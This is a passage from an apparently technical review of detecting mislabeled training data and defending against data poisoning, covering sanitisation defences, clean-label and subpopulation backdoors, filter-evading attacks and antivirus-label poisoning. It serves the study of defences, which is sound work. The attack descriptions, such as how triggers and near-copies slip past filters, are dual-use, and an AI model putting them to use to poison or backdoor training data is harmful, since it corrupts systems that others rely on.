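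These gains depend on a set of examples with trustworthy labels. A few dozen were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. When the calibration labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels, calibration made the results worse about as often as it made them better. This suggests that calibrating with such labels does no clear harm, but it doesn't support Chibane and colleagues' conclusion that calibration helps regardless of the errors. They also used correct validation labels to choose what share of the examples to remove, from 10% to 90%, so a user without any trusted labels shouldn't expect the same improvement.

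### When removing flagged examples doesn't help

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) examines Google Play data in which the labels record something slightly different from what the model should learn. An app is labelled "removed" if it had disappeared from the store by a second observation, and "stable" if it was still there. The model should predict which apps break the store's rules, but some developers withdraw harmless apps themselves, and some spam apps haven't been caught yet.

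Three detectors were run on all 870,514 apps. Isolation Forest, which looks for apps that are unusual for their label, flagged 43,527. A neighbour test flagged 232,125 apps because most of their five nearest neighbours carried the opposite label. The third flagged 264,694 apps whose label differed from the prediction of a simple classifier in five-fold cross-validation. Together, the detectors flagged 45% of the apps, but only 7,598 apps, or 0.9%, were flagged by all three.

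If the three detectors had flagged apps independently, all three would have flagged about 3,500 of the same apps. Most of the disagreement comes from Isolation Forest. The other two both flagged 129,284 apps, and Isolation Forest flagged 5.9% of those, hardly more than the 5% it flagged overall. Isolation Forest looks for unusual apps, which can be correctly labelled, so its agreement adds little evidence of an error.

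Dropping the flagged apps from the training data never improved the model. With all the training data, the model's AUROC was 0.7908, which is the probability that it ranks a removed app above a stable one.

| Training apps removed | Number removed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | −0.0009 |
| Flagged by Isolation Forest | 30,430 | −0.0026 |
| Flagged by the neighbour test | 162,690 | −0.0056 |
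| Flagged by the classifier | 185,451 | −0.0227 |
| Flagged by at least one | 275,254 | −0.0218 |

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also switched the labels of the apps on which all three detectors agreed. The AUROC rose slightly in an early version of this experiment, but they hadn't kept the validation set fixed. Redrawing or cleaning the validation data along with the training data can raise the score by making the validation data easier. After they corrected this leak, the AUROC changed by −0.0006, and by +0.0001 and −0.0055 with two looser settings of the detectors.

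The researchers still believe that many of the flagged labels are wrong, partly because a model trained only on apps flagged by all three detectors had an AUROC of 0.25, far below chance. This is weak evidence, because the detectors had selected apps whose labels contradict the usual pattern, and a model trained on them would learn the reverse pattern even if every label were correct. An outside check is more convincing. At the strictest setting, removed apps that two malware scanners had also judged harmful were flagged by all three detectors only 0.43 times as often as removed apps overall. The detectors thus tended to flag removed apps that showed no sign of malware.

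Removal has clearly worked elsewhere, for example in Brodley and Friedl's land-cover data and in the original confident-learning experiments on CIFAR-10. Srikanth and colleagues improved performance on individual classes by up to 8% in smaller sets of real images. These were chest X-rays, which a program had labelled from radiologists' reports, and images of methane-emitting sites, whose labels came from public location data that can be out of date.

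The test labels are probably the most important difference. Brodley and Friedl left theirs uncorrupted, and Srikanth and colleagues used labels agreed on by radiologists and by experts on methane emissions. The Google Play test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, so a model that learned to recognise harmless apps would be marked wrong on every one that its developer had withdrawn.

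The number of errors also matters. Fewer than 1% of the labels were flagged by all three detectors, and even if all of these were wrong, correcting them could hardly change an average over 261,155 test apps. In Srikanth and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR images with errors between similar classes, removing suspect examples helped most when 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. The larger Google Play lists probably contained many correctly labelled but difficult apps, which the model needed to learn the boundary between the two classes. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues propose reviewing a sample of the flagged apps by hand to build a corrected test set, because the current test labels can't show whether cleaning worked.

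## The same test used as a defence against poisoning

Sanitisation means removing or correcting suspicious training examples before the final training. It can work against poisoning because poisoned examples have to differ from the rest of the data to affect training, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, explains. A label that contradicts its input is one such difference, so a detector of wrong labels is an obvious defence to try.

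A defence often has to work without a person checking its output. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) considers datasets too large for anyone to inspect, where a program removes whatever it flags. Each false positive then removes a good training example, and the final model is trained on every poisoned example the program misses.

### Earlier defences

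The most direct defence measures how each example affects the model's accuracy. A version for spam filters, called Reject on Negative Impact, trained a filter on 20 emails with and without a candidate email, then compared the errors on 50 others. It repeated this with five random samples and rejected the candidate if adding it made the filter clearly worse on average. In a small test, this caught every message in an attack that used ordinary words to make the filter block legitimate mail, and it rejected none of 120 normal spam messages. It couldn't detect poison meant to block one particular future email, because the harm may not show up in the errors on the 50 comparison emails.

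Müller and colleagues object that this approach needs a training run for every example, so a dataset of 1,000 examples needs 1,000 runs. They add that it can overfit when there are few examples relative to the number of features.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, compare each label with the labels of similar examples instead. Their rule has two settings, the number of neighbours k and a threshold η between 0.5 and 1. For each training example:

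1. Find the k other training examples whose inputs are nearest to it, by ordinary (Euclidean) distance.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that carry it.
3. If that share is at least η, give the example this label. Otherwise, leave its label alone.

With k = 10 and η = 0.8, a sneaker labelled "trouser" gets the label "sneaker" if at least eight of its ten neighbours are labelled "sneaker". The rule corrects labels without removing any examples. The procedure can be repeated until no label changes.

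The defence is suited to stopping attackers who choose their flips to do as much damage as possible. Such flips tend to be far from the boundary between the classes, where nearly all the neighbours still have correct labels. Near the boundary, the rule also changes some correct labels, but Paudice and colleagues expect this to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm.

The neighbour rule was tested on three two-class tasks with 100 training examples each: breast cancer diagnosis, telling handwritten ones from sevens, and spam detection. The attacker tried flipping each label in turn, kept the flip that most increased the model's loss on separate data, and repeated this until 20% of the labels were wrong. The error rate of a linear classifier rose 2.8-fold on breast cancer, 6-fold on digits and 4.5-fold on spam. With the rule, it stayed close to the rate on clean data in all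 three tasks. When there was no attack, the rule made the classifier slightly worse.

These tests used η = 0.5. With only two classes, the most common label always has at least half of the neighbours, so the threshold had no effect and every example received its neighbours' majority label. Paudice and colleagues also chose k by testing the classifier on 100 examples that the attacker could not alter, so the defence needed some trusted data.

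The same group used trusted data more heavily in a defence based on outlier detection, described in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018). The defence trains one detector for each class on trusted examples of that class. The detector gives every new example a score, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest trusted example, and removes those that score above a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the trusted examples' scores. At the 99th percentile, the detector should remove about 1% of the genuine examples, along with any poison beyond the threshold.

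The defence worked well against an optimised attack, which moves the inputs of the poisoned examples to where they do the most damage. When the attacker added 20% poison, the error rate of a linear classifier rose from 11.2% to 19.5% on spam and from 3.7% to 39.1% on ones and sevens. The best detectors brought it back to about 11% and 7%. The defence was much less effective when the attacker only flipped random labels. With 20% poison, the error rate on spam was 18.0% without the defence and 14.9% with it. An optimised attack with no limit on where it puts its examples tends to put them far from the genuine data, while a flipped example keeps a normal input and is closer to the class on its label.

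A defence of this kind also depends on the trusted data being clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite tests of five other defences that rely on a verified set. All five failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, and one did worse than random when a single image among 100 was poisoned.

Two defences from 2018 come closer to the method that Müller and Markert used for accidental errors. Koh and colleagues describe a "loss" defence that trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and discards the examples the model fits worst. The user decides what share of each class to discard, for example 5%. For a neural network with the usual loss, ranking examples this way gives the same result as ranking them by self-confidence. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) alternates between training a model and selecting the examples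 with the lowest loss. It applies this method to wrong labels and to a backdoor attack.

### The 2021 algorithm

Müller and colleagues wanted a defence that needed neither trusted data nor a known poison rate. They took the scoring step from Müller and Markert's tool and added a rule for deciding how many examples to remove:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison, and sort the examples by self-confidence, lowest first.
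2. Find the point where the sorted values rise most steeply, measuring the slope over a small sliding window.
3. Remove every example up to that point, and train the model again on the rest.
4. Repeat until the result stops changing.

Suppose the sorted values for ten examples are 0.04, 0.09, 0.81, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The steepest rise is between the second and the third, so the defence removes two examples and estimates that 20% of the data is poisoned. A perfect model would give every poisoned label a probability of 0 and every correct one a probability of 1, so the curve would have a single step between the poisoned examples and the correct ones. Müller and colleagues argue that the steepest rise approximates this step well when the model is imperfect.

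With Müller and Markert's tool, a person decides how many examples to review and which of their labels are wrong. The 2021 defence makes both decisions automatically, and the share it removes is also an estimate of the poison rate. But a sorted curve always has a steepest point, so the defence removes some examples even from clean data. If the curve rises gradually, small irregularities may determine where the cut falls. Müller and colleagues also mention giving the sorted list to an expert, which avoids this problem.

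In the first round, the predictions are in-sample. Later rounds score the whole dataset again, so removed examples get out-of-sample predictions and can return if they were removed by mistake. But a poisoned example that the first round misses stays in the training data, and the next model learns from its label again.

Müller and colleagues use a high learning rate and early stopping to limit memorisation. Their main network has one inner layer of only ten neurons, but for a picture of 784 pixels it still has nearly 8,000 weights, while some of their training sets have little more than 100 examples. It could probably memorise the labels if it trained for long enough, so early stopping matters even for a network this small.

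### The attacks and the tests

The tests cover untargeted attacks, which Müller and colleagues call denial-of-service poisoning. The simpler of their two attacks is random label flipping. The other is an optimised attack called back-gradient optimisation. It chooses a set of poisoned examples P to solve

maximise L(V, w\*) over P, where w\* minimises L(T ∪ P, w) over w

Here L is the loss, V is the attacker's validation data, T is the clean training data and w is the model's weights. The attacker wants a model trained on T and the poison P together to do as badly as possible on V. This is hard to solve because any change to the poison also changes the trained model. The attack therefore starts with genuine examples, gives them wrong labels, and moves their inputs step by step in the direction that increases the loss. It estimates that direction by tracing a limited number of training steps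 backwards. The attacker is assumed to know everything about the model and its training data.

Müller and colleagues used seven small datasets with 100 to 300 clean training examples each. Two contain handwritten digits, two contain clothes from Fashion-MNIST, and the other three contain breast cancer measurements, spam emails and artificial points in a plane. The clothes are easy to tell apart, since one task is to distinguish trousers from sneakers and the other is to distinguish trousers, shirts and sandals. Neither could include a dress labelled "pullover", like picture 42018.

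With 10% poison, mean accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.90 under random flips and to 0.88 under the optimised attack. The six-point loss from random flips is within the range Khan and Abusaqer measured for linear models at the same poisoning rate.

In tests, two rounds of the defence raised mean accuracy from 0.89 under the optimised attack to 0.94, recovering about five of the seven percentage points lost. Müller and colleagues say they also applied the defence to random label flips, but their detailed results are for the optimised attack. Those results may not hold for random flips, because Paudice and colleagues had found that outlier detection, at least, worked very differently against the two attacks.

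### What the error rates mean

Müller and colleagues report a mean false positive rate of 0.016 and a mean false negative rate of 0.022, but about 22% of the poisoned examples stayed in the data. A false negative rate normally means the share of poisoned examples that a defence misses, which would be about 0.22 here.

Both error columns in these results must be shares of all the examples, because the random baseline has a value of 0.09 in each. If 10% of the data is poisoned and a program flags 10% at random, it misses 90% of the poison, so the usual false negative rate would be 0.90. As a share of all the examples, the missed poison is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the false positives are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

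The estimated poison rates confirm this. The defence flags the poisoned examples it catches and the clean ones it mistakes for poison. If FN and FP are shares of the whole dataset, then:

estimated poison rate = 0.10 − FN + FP

For the spam data, this gives 0.10 − 0.055 + 0.028 = 0.073, and the reported estimate is 0.072. With the usual definitions, the defence would have flagged 0.10 × (1 − 0.055) + 0.90 × 0.028 = 0.120 of the data. The formula matches all seven datasets to within about 0.001. The remaining gap is probably because the true poisoning rate is not always exactly 0.10. In at least one dataset, the attack added 11 poisoned examples to 100 clean ones, so the true rate is 11/111, or 0.099.

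The table converts the reported figures into the share of poisoned examples that the defence kept and the share of clean examples that it removed.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, after defence | Poison left in | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Trousers, sandals and shirts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 8% | 2% |
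| Digits 1, 5 and 6 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 8% | 2% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 13% | 2% |
| Breast cancer | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 34% | 3% |
| Points in a plane | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 34% | 1% |
| Spam | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 55% | 3% |
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 22% | 2% |

In a set of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned, the defence would on average remove 78 poisoned and 16 clean examples and leave 22 poisoned ones. For the spam data, it would remove 45 poisoned and 28 clean examples and leave 55 poisoned ones.

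The defence did well on the images and much worse on the other data. On spam, the network was only 88% accurate even without an attack, so it probably gave many correct labels a low probability too. The defence may have done worse on the points for a different reason. In one example from the paper, the attack moved a point far from its starting position, towards the edge of the data. If there are few clean examples nearby, a network can easily fit the wrong label and give it a high self-confidence.

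Accuracy makes the weaker results look better than they are. On the spam data, accuracy rose by three points, but the test loss, which also depends on how confident the model is in its mistakes, fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. Without an attack, it was 0.47. On the breast cancer data, the test loss fell from 0.32 to 0.31, compared with 0.14 without an attack.

An accurate estimate of the poison rate doesn't mean the defence has found the right examples either. On the breast cancer data, the estimate was 8.8%, close to the true 10%, even though a third of the poisoned examples had not been removed. Clean examples removed by mistake made up most of the shortfall.

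Müller and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network on the four image datasets. About 4% of the poisoned labels remained after filtering, and mean accuracy rose from 0.94 to 0.98. When they lowered the poison rate to 5% and used the ten-neuron network on all seven datasets, about a sixth of the poisoned labels remained, and accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.95.

With no poison, the defence removed 1.9% of the data on average, ranging from 0.9% to 2.8% across datasets. Accuracy fell by one point on two datasets and did not change on the other five. Running the defence on clean data therefore seems to do little harm, at least when the classes are balanced. But a short list of removed examples doesn't prove that someone has attacked the data. Clean examples made up about 17% of those removed at a poison rate of 10%, about 32% at 5%, and all of them at 0%.

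### Comparison with earlier defences

Müller and colleagues compared their defence with the neighbour rule and two kinds of outlier detection. One kind scores an example by distance. The other, the local outlier factor, scores an example by how isolated it is compared with its neighbours. The table gives the average number of errors per 1,000 examples, about 100 of which were poisoned.

| Defence | Clean examples removed | Poisoned examples missed |
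|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence with automatic cut | 16 | 22 |
| Nearest neighbours | 31 | 18 |
| Outliers by distance | 47 | 36 |
| Outliers by local outlier factor | 37 | 31 |

The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the new defence improves false positive and false negative rates by at least 50%. The defence removed 48% fewer clean examples than the neighbour rule, which is close to the claimed 50%, and 57% to 66% fewer than the outlier detectors. But it missed only 29% to 39% less poison than the outlier detectors, and about 22% more poison than the neighbour rule.

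Most of its advantage over the neighbour rule comes from the spam data, where the neighbour rule removed 98 clean examples per thousand and the new defence removed 28. On the other six datasets, the two made almost the same number of errors in total, about 32 and 30 per thousand.

Müller and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the other methods to the "curse of dimensionality", the tendency of distances to become less informative as the number of features grows. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. The neighbour rule made no errors on trousers and sneakers, which have 784 features, and did worst on spam, which has 57. How the features were prepared may matter more. In their outlier experiments, Paudice and colleagues had dropped three of the 57 spam features and reduced the others to whether a word occurs.

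The comparison also changed the neighbour rule to remove examples instead of correcting them, and only if more than 60% of ten neighbours shared a different label. Paudice and colleagues had used a threshold of 50%, chosen the number of neighbours with trusted data, and found that higher thresholds catch fewer flipped labels. The rule might therefore have done better with its original settings. Müller and colleagues describe the outlier detectors as trained on a small share of trusted data. Their own defence did not receive this data, so its lower error rates are more impressive in that comparison.

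Self-confidence seems about as good as the neighbour rule at finding this kind of poison and somewhat better at sparing clean examples. With only seven small datasets, the difference in missed poison is too small to show that either method is better at finding it.

### Limits and later work

Müller and colleagues expect their defence to do worse when some classes are much smaller than others, because the model has to learn from the clean examples what the poisoned labels should be. A small class has few clean examples. Its correct labels may also have low self-confidence, as in Chibane and colleagues' test with two crescents, so an automatic cut could remove much of the class unnoticed.

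They also call for tests on more datasets, attacks and learning algorithms. They expect the defence to work with any algorithm that generalises well enough, but they did not test it on a large network, which might memorise the poisoned labels before it scores them. They also did not test it with more than 10% poison.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the automatic cut. Later researchers have used the simpler version, which removes a fixed share of the examples. For example, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) tested its attack against a defence that removes the 3% of training examples with the largest loss. Other work tries to make the model more robust. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes FLORAL, which trains a model on deliberately poisoned labels so that it learns to withstand them. This method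 does not depend on finding every wrong label.

The attacker in the 2021 tests knew the model and the training data but did not try to get past a filter. Koh and colleagues had found that none of the existing attacks they tried could evade the defences they studied, including the loss defence, but they then designed new attacks that could. They warn that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security.

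## Poisoned examples that the test misses

Low self-confidence suggests a wrong label only if most labels are right and the judging model has learned what the examples of each class have in common. An attacker, unlike an honest labeller, has a reason to interfere with either condition.

### Backdoors with correct labels

In a standard backdoor attack, every picture with the trigger carries the attacker's chosen label, which is plainly wrong for most of them. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a simple filter can expose the attack. They hid 100 such pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to rank the whole set by loss. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

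Only about 20 of the 300 pictures on the list (7%) were poisoned, but a random selection of 300 would probably have contained one or none. A person looking through the list would probably notice the poisoned pictures, because they had the same odd pattern in the corner and the same wrong label. Automatically deleting all 300 would have worked less well, because it would have left about 80 poisoned pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues found that about 75 are enough to plant this backdoor.

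Adding the trigger to correctly labelled pictures rarely works well as an attack. When the researchers did this to a quarter of the pictures in the target class, the trigger worked more than half of the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a correctly labelled bird by its appearance, so it learns little about the trigger.

Their clean-label backdoor therefore makes the poisoned pictures harder for a network to recognise, but changes them so little that a person still agrees with the label. With only 75 poisoned pictures, 0.15% of the training set, the trigger worked more than half the time for half of the classes. A version with a fainter trigger needed at least 300 poisoned pictures. Neither version visibly affected ordinary test accuracy. Throughout training, the poisoned pictures had about the same loss as clean ones, and often a much lower one, so ranking by loss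 would not have exposed them.

The low loss came from the trigger, since the same pictures without it kept a high loss throughout training. A judging model that had never learned the trigger might therefore rank the pictures as suspicious, but a reviewer would see a bird labelled "bird" and probably keep the picture.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, examined 500 clean-label poisons that target a single picture without a trigger, and found that only about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when a network trained from scratch. Dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed many clean pictures without eliminating the effective poisons. Grouping the examples of each class by gradient and dropping those that end up alone worked better, because the effective poisons resemble neither their own class nor each other.

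*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering the training data still works against many attacks that use a fixed patch and wrong labels. Filtering struggles with triggers that differ from picture to picture. It also can't find a backdoor that an attacker has written directly into the weights of a finished model, since the training data may contain no trace of it.

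### A wrong majority in a small group

Wrong labels can be rare overall and still be the majority for one kind of example, as with the fax cover sheets, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of clothing, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, and 600 of the sandals have high heels. An attacker labels 500 of these 600 "ankle boot". Only 5% of the labels in the dataset are wrong, but 83% of the heeled sandals are mislabelled.

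A model that can tell heeled sandals from other shoes learns these proportions. It gives every heeled sandal a probability of about 0.83 for "ankle boot" and 0.17 for "sandal", whatever its given label. If the model is certain and correct about all the other pictures, the detectors described earlier behave as follows:

| Detector | The 500 wrong labels | The 100 correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Score 0.83 | Score 0.17, top of the list for review |
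| Plain disagreement | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Ten nearest neighbours, simple majority | Nearly all kept | Nearly all changed to "ankle boot" |
| Confident learning | Left out of the count | Left out of the count |

Confident learning at least avoids flagging the correct labels. Its threshold for "ankle boot" is the average predicted probability of that class over the 1,000 real boots and 500 sandals labelled "ankle boot", which is (1,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.83)/1,500 = 0.94. The threshold for "sandal" is (400 × 1 + 100 × 0.17)/500 = 0.83. A heeled sandal's probabilities are 0.83 for "ankle boot" and 0.17 for "sandal", both below their thresholds, so the method finds no errors.

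Cross-validation doesn't help, because these errors, like other systematic ones, occur in every fold. Deleting the examples with the lowest self-confidence would remove the only correct labels in the group.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks of this type and found them effective on a variety of datasets and models. Unlike a backdoor, such an attack needs no trigger, because the trained model misclassifies ordinary members of the targeted group. The researchers also showed experimentally that existing defences had limits against these attacks, and proved that under some assumptions no defence is possible. The sandal example suggests why, since a defender who sees only the data can hardly distinguish the attack from a labelling rule that counts most heeled sandals as boots.

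*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested many groups in Adult, a standard dataset about people's incomes, and found that some were much easier to attack than others. *Fragile Giants* (2024), which studies a version of the attack that only flips labels, describes defining the target group by clustering a model's internal representations. A defender can't always guess which groups to check, because a group defined this way may not match any category a reviewer would think of.

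### Triggers that the judging model has learned

Even with cross-validation, the model that judges a poisoned example can train on others with the same trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a white square to 100 pictures of sneakers and labels them "coat". Five-fold cross-validation puts about 20 of them in each fold, so the model that judges each picture has trained on about 80 others with the square, all labelled "coat". If it has learned to associate the square with "coat", it gives that label a high probability and the picture passes the test.

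More folds make this slightly worse. With ten folds, each judging model trains on about 90 of the other poisoned pictures, and even with two folds it trains on about 50. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) report in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that several powerful attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Putting all the pictures with the square into one fold would solve the problem, as it does for duplicates, but the defender would first need to know that the square is the trigger.

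Backdoor examples can look less suspicious than clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and recorded the average loss during training. Under every attack, the loss fell much faster on the backdoor examples than on the clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Learning to recognise a small fixed pattern is much easier than learning to tell cats from dogs. The loss tended to fall faster for stronger attacks, because an attack works well only if the network learns the trigger easily.

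Against such an attack, a filter that removes the examples with the lowest self-confidence mostly removes clean pictures that are hard to recognise. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned and the filter deletes 5% of the examples, all of them clean, the poisoned share rises to 10.5%.

### Looking for labels that are too easy to learn

A defender could instead remove the examples with the lowest loss. Li, Koren and colleagues found that this doesn't work well on its own. Even when backdoor examples have a low loss on average, some have a high loss and escape removal, and a few dozen of these may be enough for the attack to work. Later in training, many clean examples also have a low loss, so the filter becomes inaccurate.

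Their defence, anti-backdoor learning, first makes the difference larger and then uses it:

1. During early training, whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, push it back up. Clean examples then stay near this level, while many backdoor examples still fall below it because the network learns them so quickly.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Continue training on the rest, but also train the network to get the set-aside examples wrong.

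The last step minimises the average loss on the remaining data minus the average loss on the set-aside examples. This works even if the set-aside examples include only some of the poisoned ones, because backdoor examples usually share one target label, so unlearning the link between trigger and label on a few of them weakens it for all. The researchers report that setting aside 1% of the data was enough even when half of it was poisoned.

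Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, train a model for judging examples to be as good as possible at the backdoor and bad at everything else. Their defence, HARVEY, trains an ordinary model and takes the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poison. It then trains a new model to learn this half and unlearn the other, uses that model to split the data again, and repeats the process for several rounds. With each round, a larger share of the suspects are poisoned, so the next model specialises more in the backdoor.

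To split the data, HARVEY uses a measure called reverse cross-entropy, which for an example with given label y reduces to

loss = C × (1 − p(y))

Here C is a constant and p(y) is the probability of the given label, so the loss is another form of self-confidence. HARVEY treats an example as poisoned if the loss is below C/2, which means a self-confidence above 0.5. HARVEY's judging model has learned the poison instead of the clean pattern, so HARVEY rejects examples with high scores, whereas Müller and Markert's tool sends those with low scores to a reviewer.

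The specialised model also accepts clean examples of the target class, because it has learned to give that label so readily. HARVEY therefore uses the first-round model, which retains some information about ordinary pictures, to pick clean examples out of the suspects. It then trains the final model on everything it hasn't rejected.

The table shows how often the final model assigned pictures with the trigger to the attacker's class, followed by its accuracy on clean pictures. The network is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

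| Attack | No defence | Anti-backdoor learning | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 100% / 93.8% | 0.4% / 90.7% | 0.6% / 93.3% |
| Pattern blended into the picture (Blend) | 100% / 94.0% | 6.6% / 87.7% | 0.6% / 93.4% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 100% / 94.3% | 0.8% / 79.4% | 0.5% / 93.5% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.9% / 93.4% | 55.8% / 88.7% | 1.2% / 93.6% |

In the clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures have correct labels, so a search for wrong labels would miss them. HARVEY identified 99.9% of them because their labels were too easy to predict. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the blended pattern still worked almost every time after anti-backdoor learning, but on only 0.07% of pictures after HARVEY.

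HARVEY also discards many clean examples. Against the blended pattern on CIFAR-10, it removed all 5,000 poisoned pictures and about 2,200 of the 45,000 clean ones. This hardly affected accuracy, and the whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. Losing clean examples could matter more when nobody has attacked the data. Li, Koren and colleagues warn that searching for backdoor examples may then remove a lot of valuable data.

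The experiments in the table also used a lot of poison. Three attacks poisoned 10% of the dataset, and the clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class. An attack with 100 poisoned examples would give HARVEY much less to learn from. HARVEY also doesn't replace the ordinary test. A randomly flipped label has no trigger that makes it easy to predict, so a model that has learned only the backdoor should give it a low probability, and HARVEY would keep the example.

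### Attacks designed around the filter

The attacks by Koh and colleagues need no trigger and are meant to lower accuracy in general. Each of five filters removed the most unusual 5% of each class, judged by training loss, distance to nearby examples, distance to the centre of the class or similar measures. The attackers could add poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data, so every filter could have removed all of them without reaching its 5% limit.

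Adding 3% poison raised a linear classifier's test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of emails for spam detection, and from 12% to 29% on IMDb film reviews, even with whichever filter limited the damage most. On Enron, the attackers added about 124 emails to 4,137 clean ones, and the filter removed more than 200 emails.

The filters failed partly because the poisoned examples were close together. Each one has near neighbours, so it doesn't stand out to a detector that looks for isolated examples. The poisoned examples don't stand out by loss either, because a model trained on the data can lower its loss on all of them by fitting one. Concentrating the poison doesn't necessarily weaken an attack. The researchers proved that for common two-class linear models, copies of two distinct examples can have the same effect as any more varied set, provided the filter's limits stay fixed.

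The loss filter, and probably the 2021 defence, can also fail because a successful attack shifts the model used to check the data towards the attacker's pattern. The poisoned examples then fit the model well, and the correct labels that contradict the pattern have a high loss.

However, an attacker has to plan for this. Against the loss filter on Enron, an earlier attack that did not keep the loss low reached a test error of only 10%. All three of the new attacks also did much less damage against the loss filter when the defender trained the model differently from what the attacker expected, for example by making a single pass through the data or using another loss function. They remained effective against the other filters. Scores from a model thus seem harder to evade than distances if the attacker doesn't know how the model was trained.

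Koh and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of information, including the test data, the clean training data and the defender's training procedure. Even so, one of their three attacks had no appreciable effect on telling handwritten ones from sevens, and it raised the error on pictures of dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%. A person could also sometimes spot the poison, since a poisoned email is only a list of word counts that may not correspond to any real sentence. Clean-label poisons, by contrast, look right to a person but may still be statistical outliers.

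Attackers who could only flip labels did much less damage in these tests. The researchers concluded that an attacker seems to need control of the inputs to have a large effect when the defender filters the data. This is reassuring about crowd workers who want to lower overall accuracy, but less so about attackers with narrower goals. FLIP, for example, plants a backdoor by flipping labels alone.

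### When the source of the labels is the target

Malware detectors often learn from files labelled by antivirus programs, because there are too many to analyse by hand. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, showed that an attacker can exploit this without access to the dataset or the detector. Very small changes to a file can reverse the antivirus verdict while barely changing the overall features that a detector may learn from. If the altered files end up in a training set, they will have the wrong labels.

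The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and trained eight detectors on labels from 13 antivirus engines. With 100 poisoned files per target, 0.06% of the training set, the detectors misclassified the unaltered targets 92% of the time on average. Attacking all 60 targets together required poisoning 3.7% of the training data. The detectors' average F1 score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 points from 97.43%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

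Six defences made little difference, and the attack still succeeded in 82% to 87% of cases, depending on the defence. Filtering by loss was the most effective on average. It reduced the success rate from 100% to 55% for one detector, but had a much smaller effect for most of the others.

Yang, Wang and colleagues explain that these defences rely on poisoned files looking abnormal, while theirs are valid programs that closely resemble normal ones. Another reason may be that each target has about 100 near-copies around it with the same wrong label, so the poison forms a local majority, as with the heeled sandals. Random folds would not separate the copies. Using several antivirus engines instead of one doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can alter a file until all of them change their verdict.

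The researchers recommend recording where each file came from and limiting the number or weight of very similar files. They also advise running or manually inspecting files when the engines disagree about them or their verdicts change suddenly. These measures rely on signs of the attack that don't appear in a classifier's predictions.

The success rates apply only if the poisoned files reach the training set, which checks of this kind might prevent. The researchers also tested altered files on VirusTotal, a public service that combines results from more than 70 engines. The average number of engines that flagged a harmless program as malicious rose from 0 to about 26, above the threshold of about ten that many dataset builders use. For malicious programs, the average fell from 52 to 29, which is still far too many for a "harmless" label. Getting harmless software labelled as malware therefore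 looks practical, but getting malware labelled as harmless has so far worked only with the smaller set of engines.

### Limiting the effect of poison without finding it

Some defences work without finding the poisoned examples. For a stated number r, a certificate against label flips proves that changing any r or fewer training labels would leave a particular prediction the same. So if the labels are already poisoned but the attacker flipped at most r of them, the model gives the same answer as it would have given with the original labels, though that answer may be wrong.

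One way to obtain such a guarantee is to split the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each and let them vote. The split must not depend on the labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, explain that a flipped label can then affect only one classifier, so at least this many flips are harmless:

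r = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

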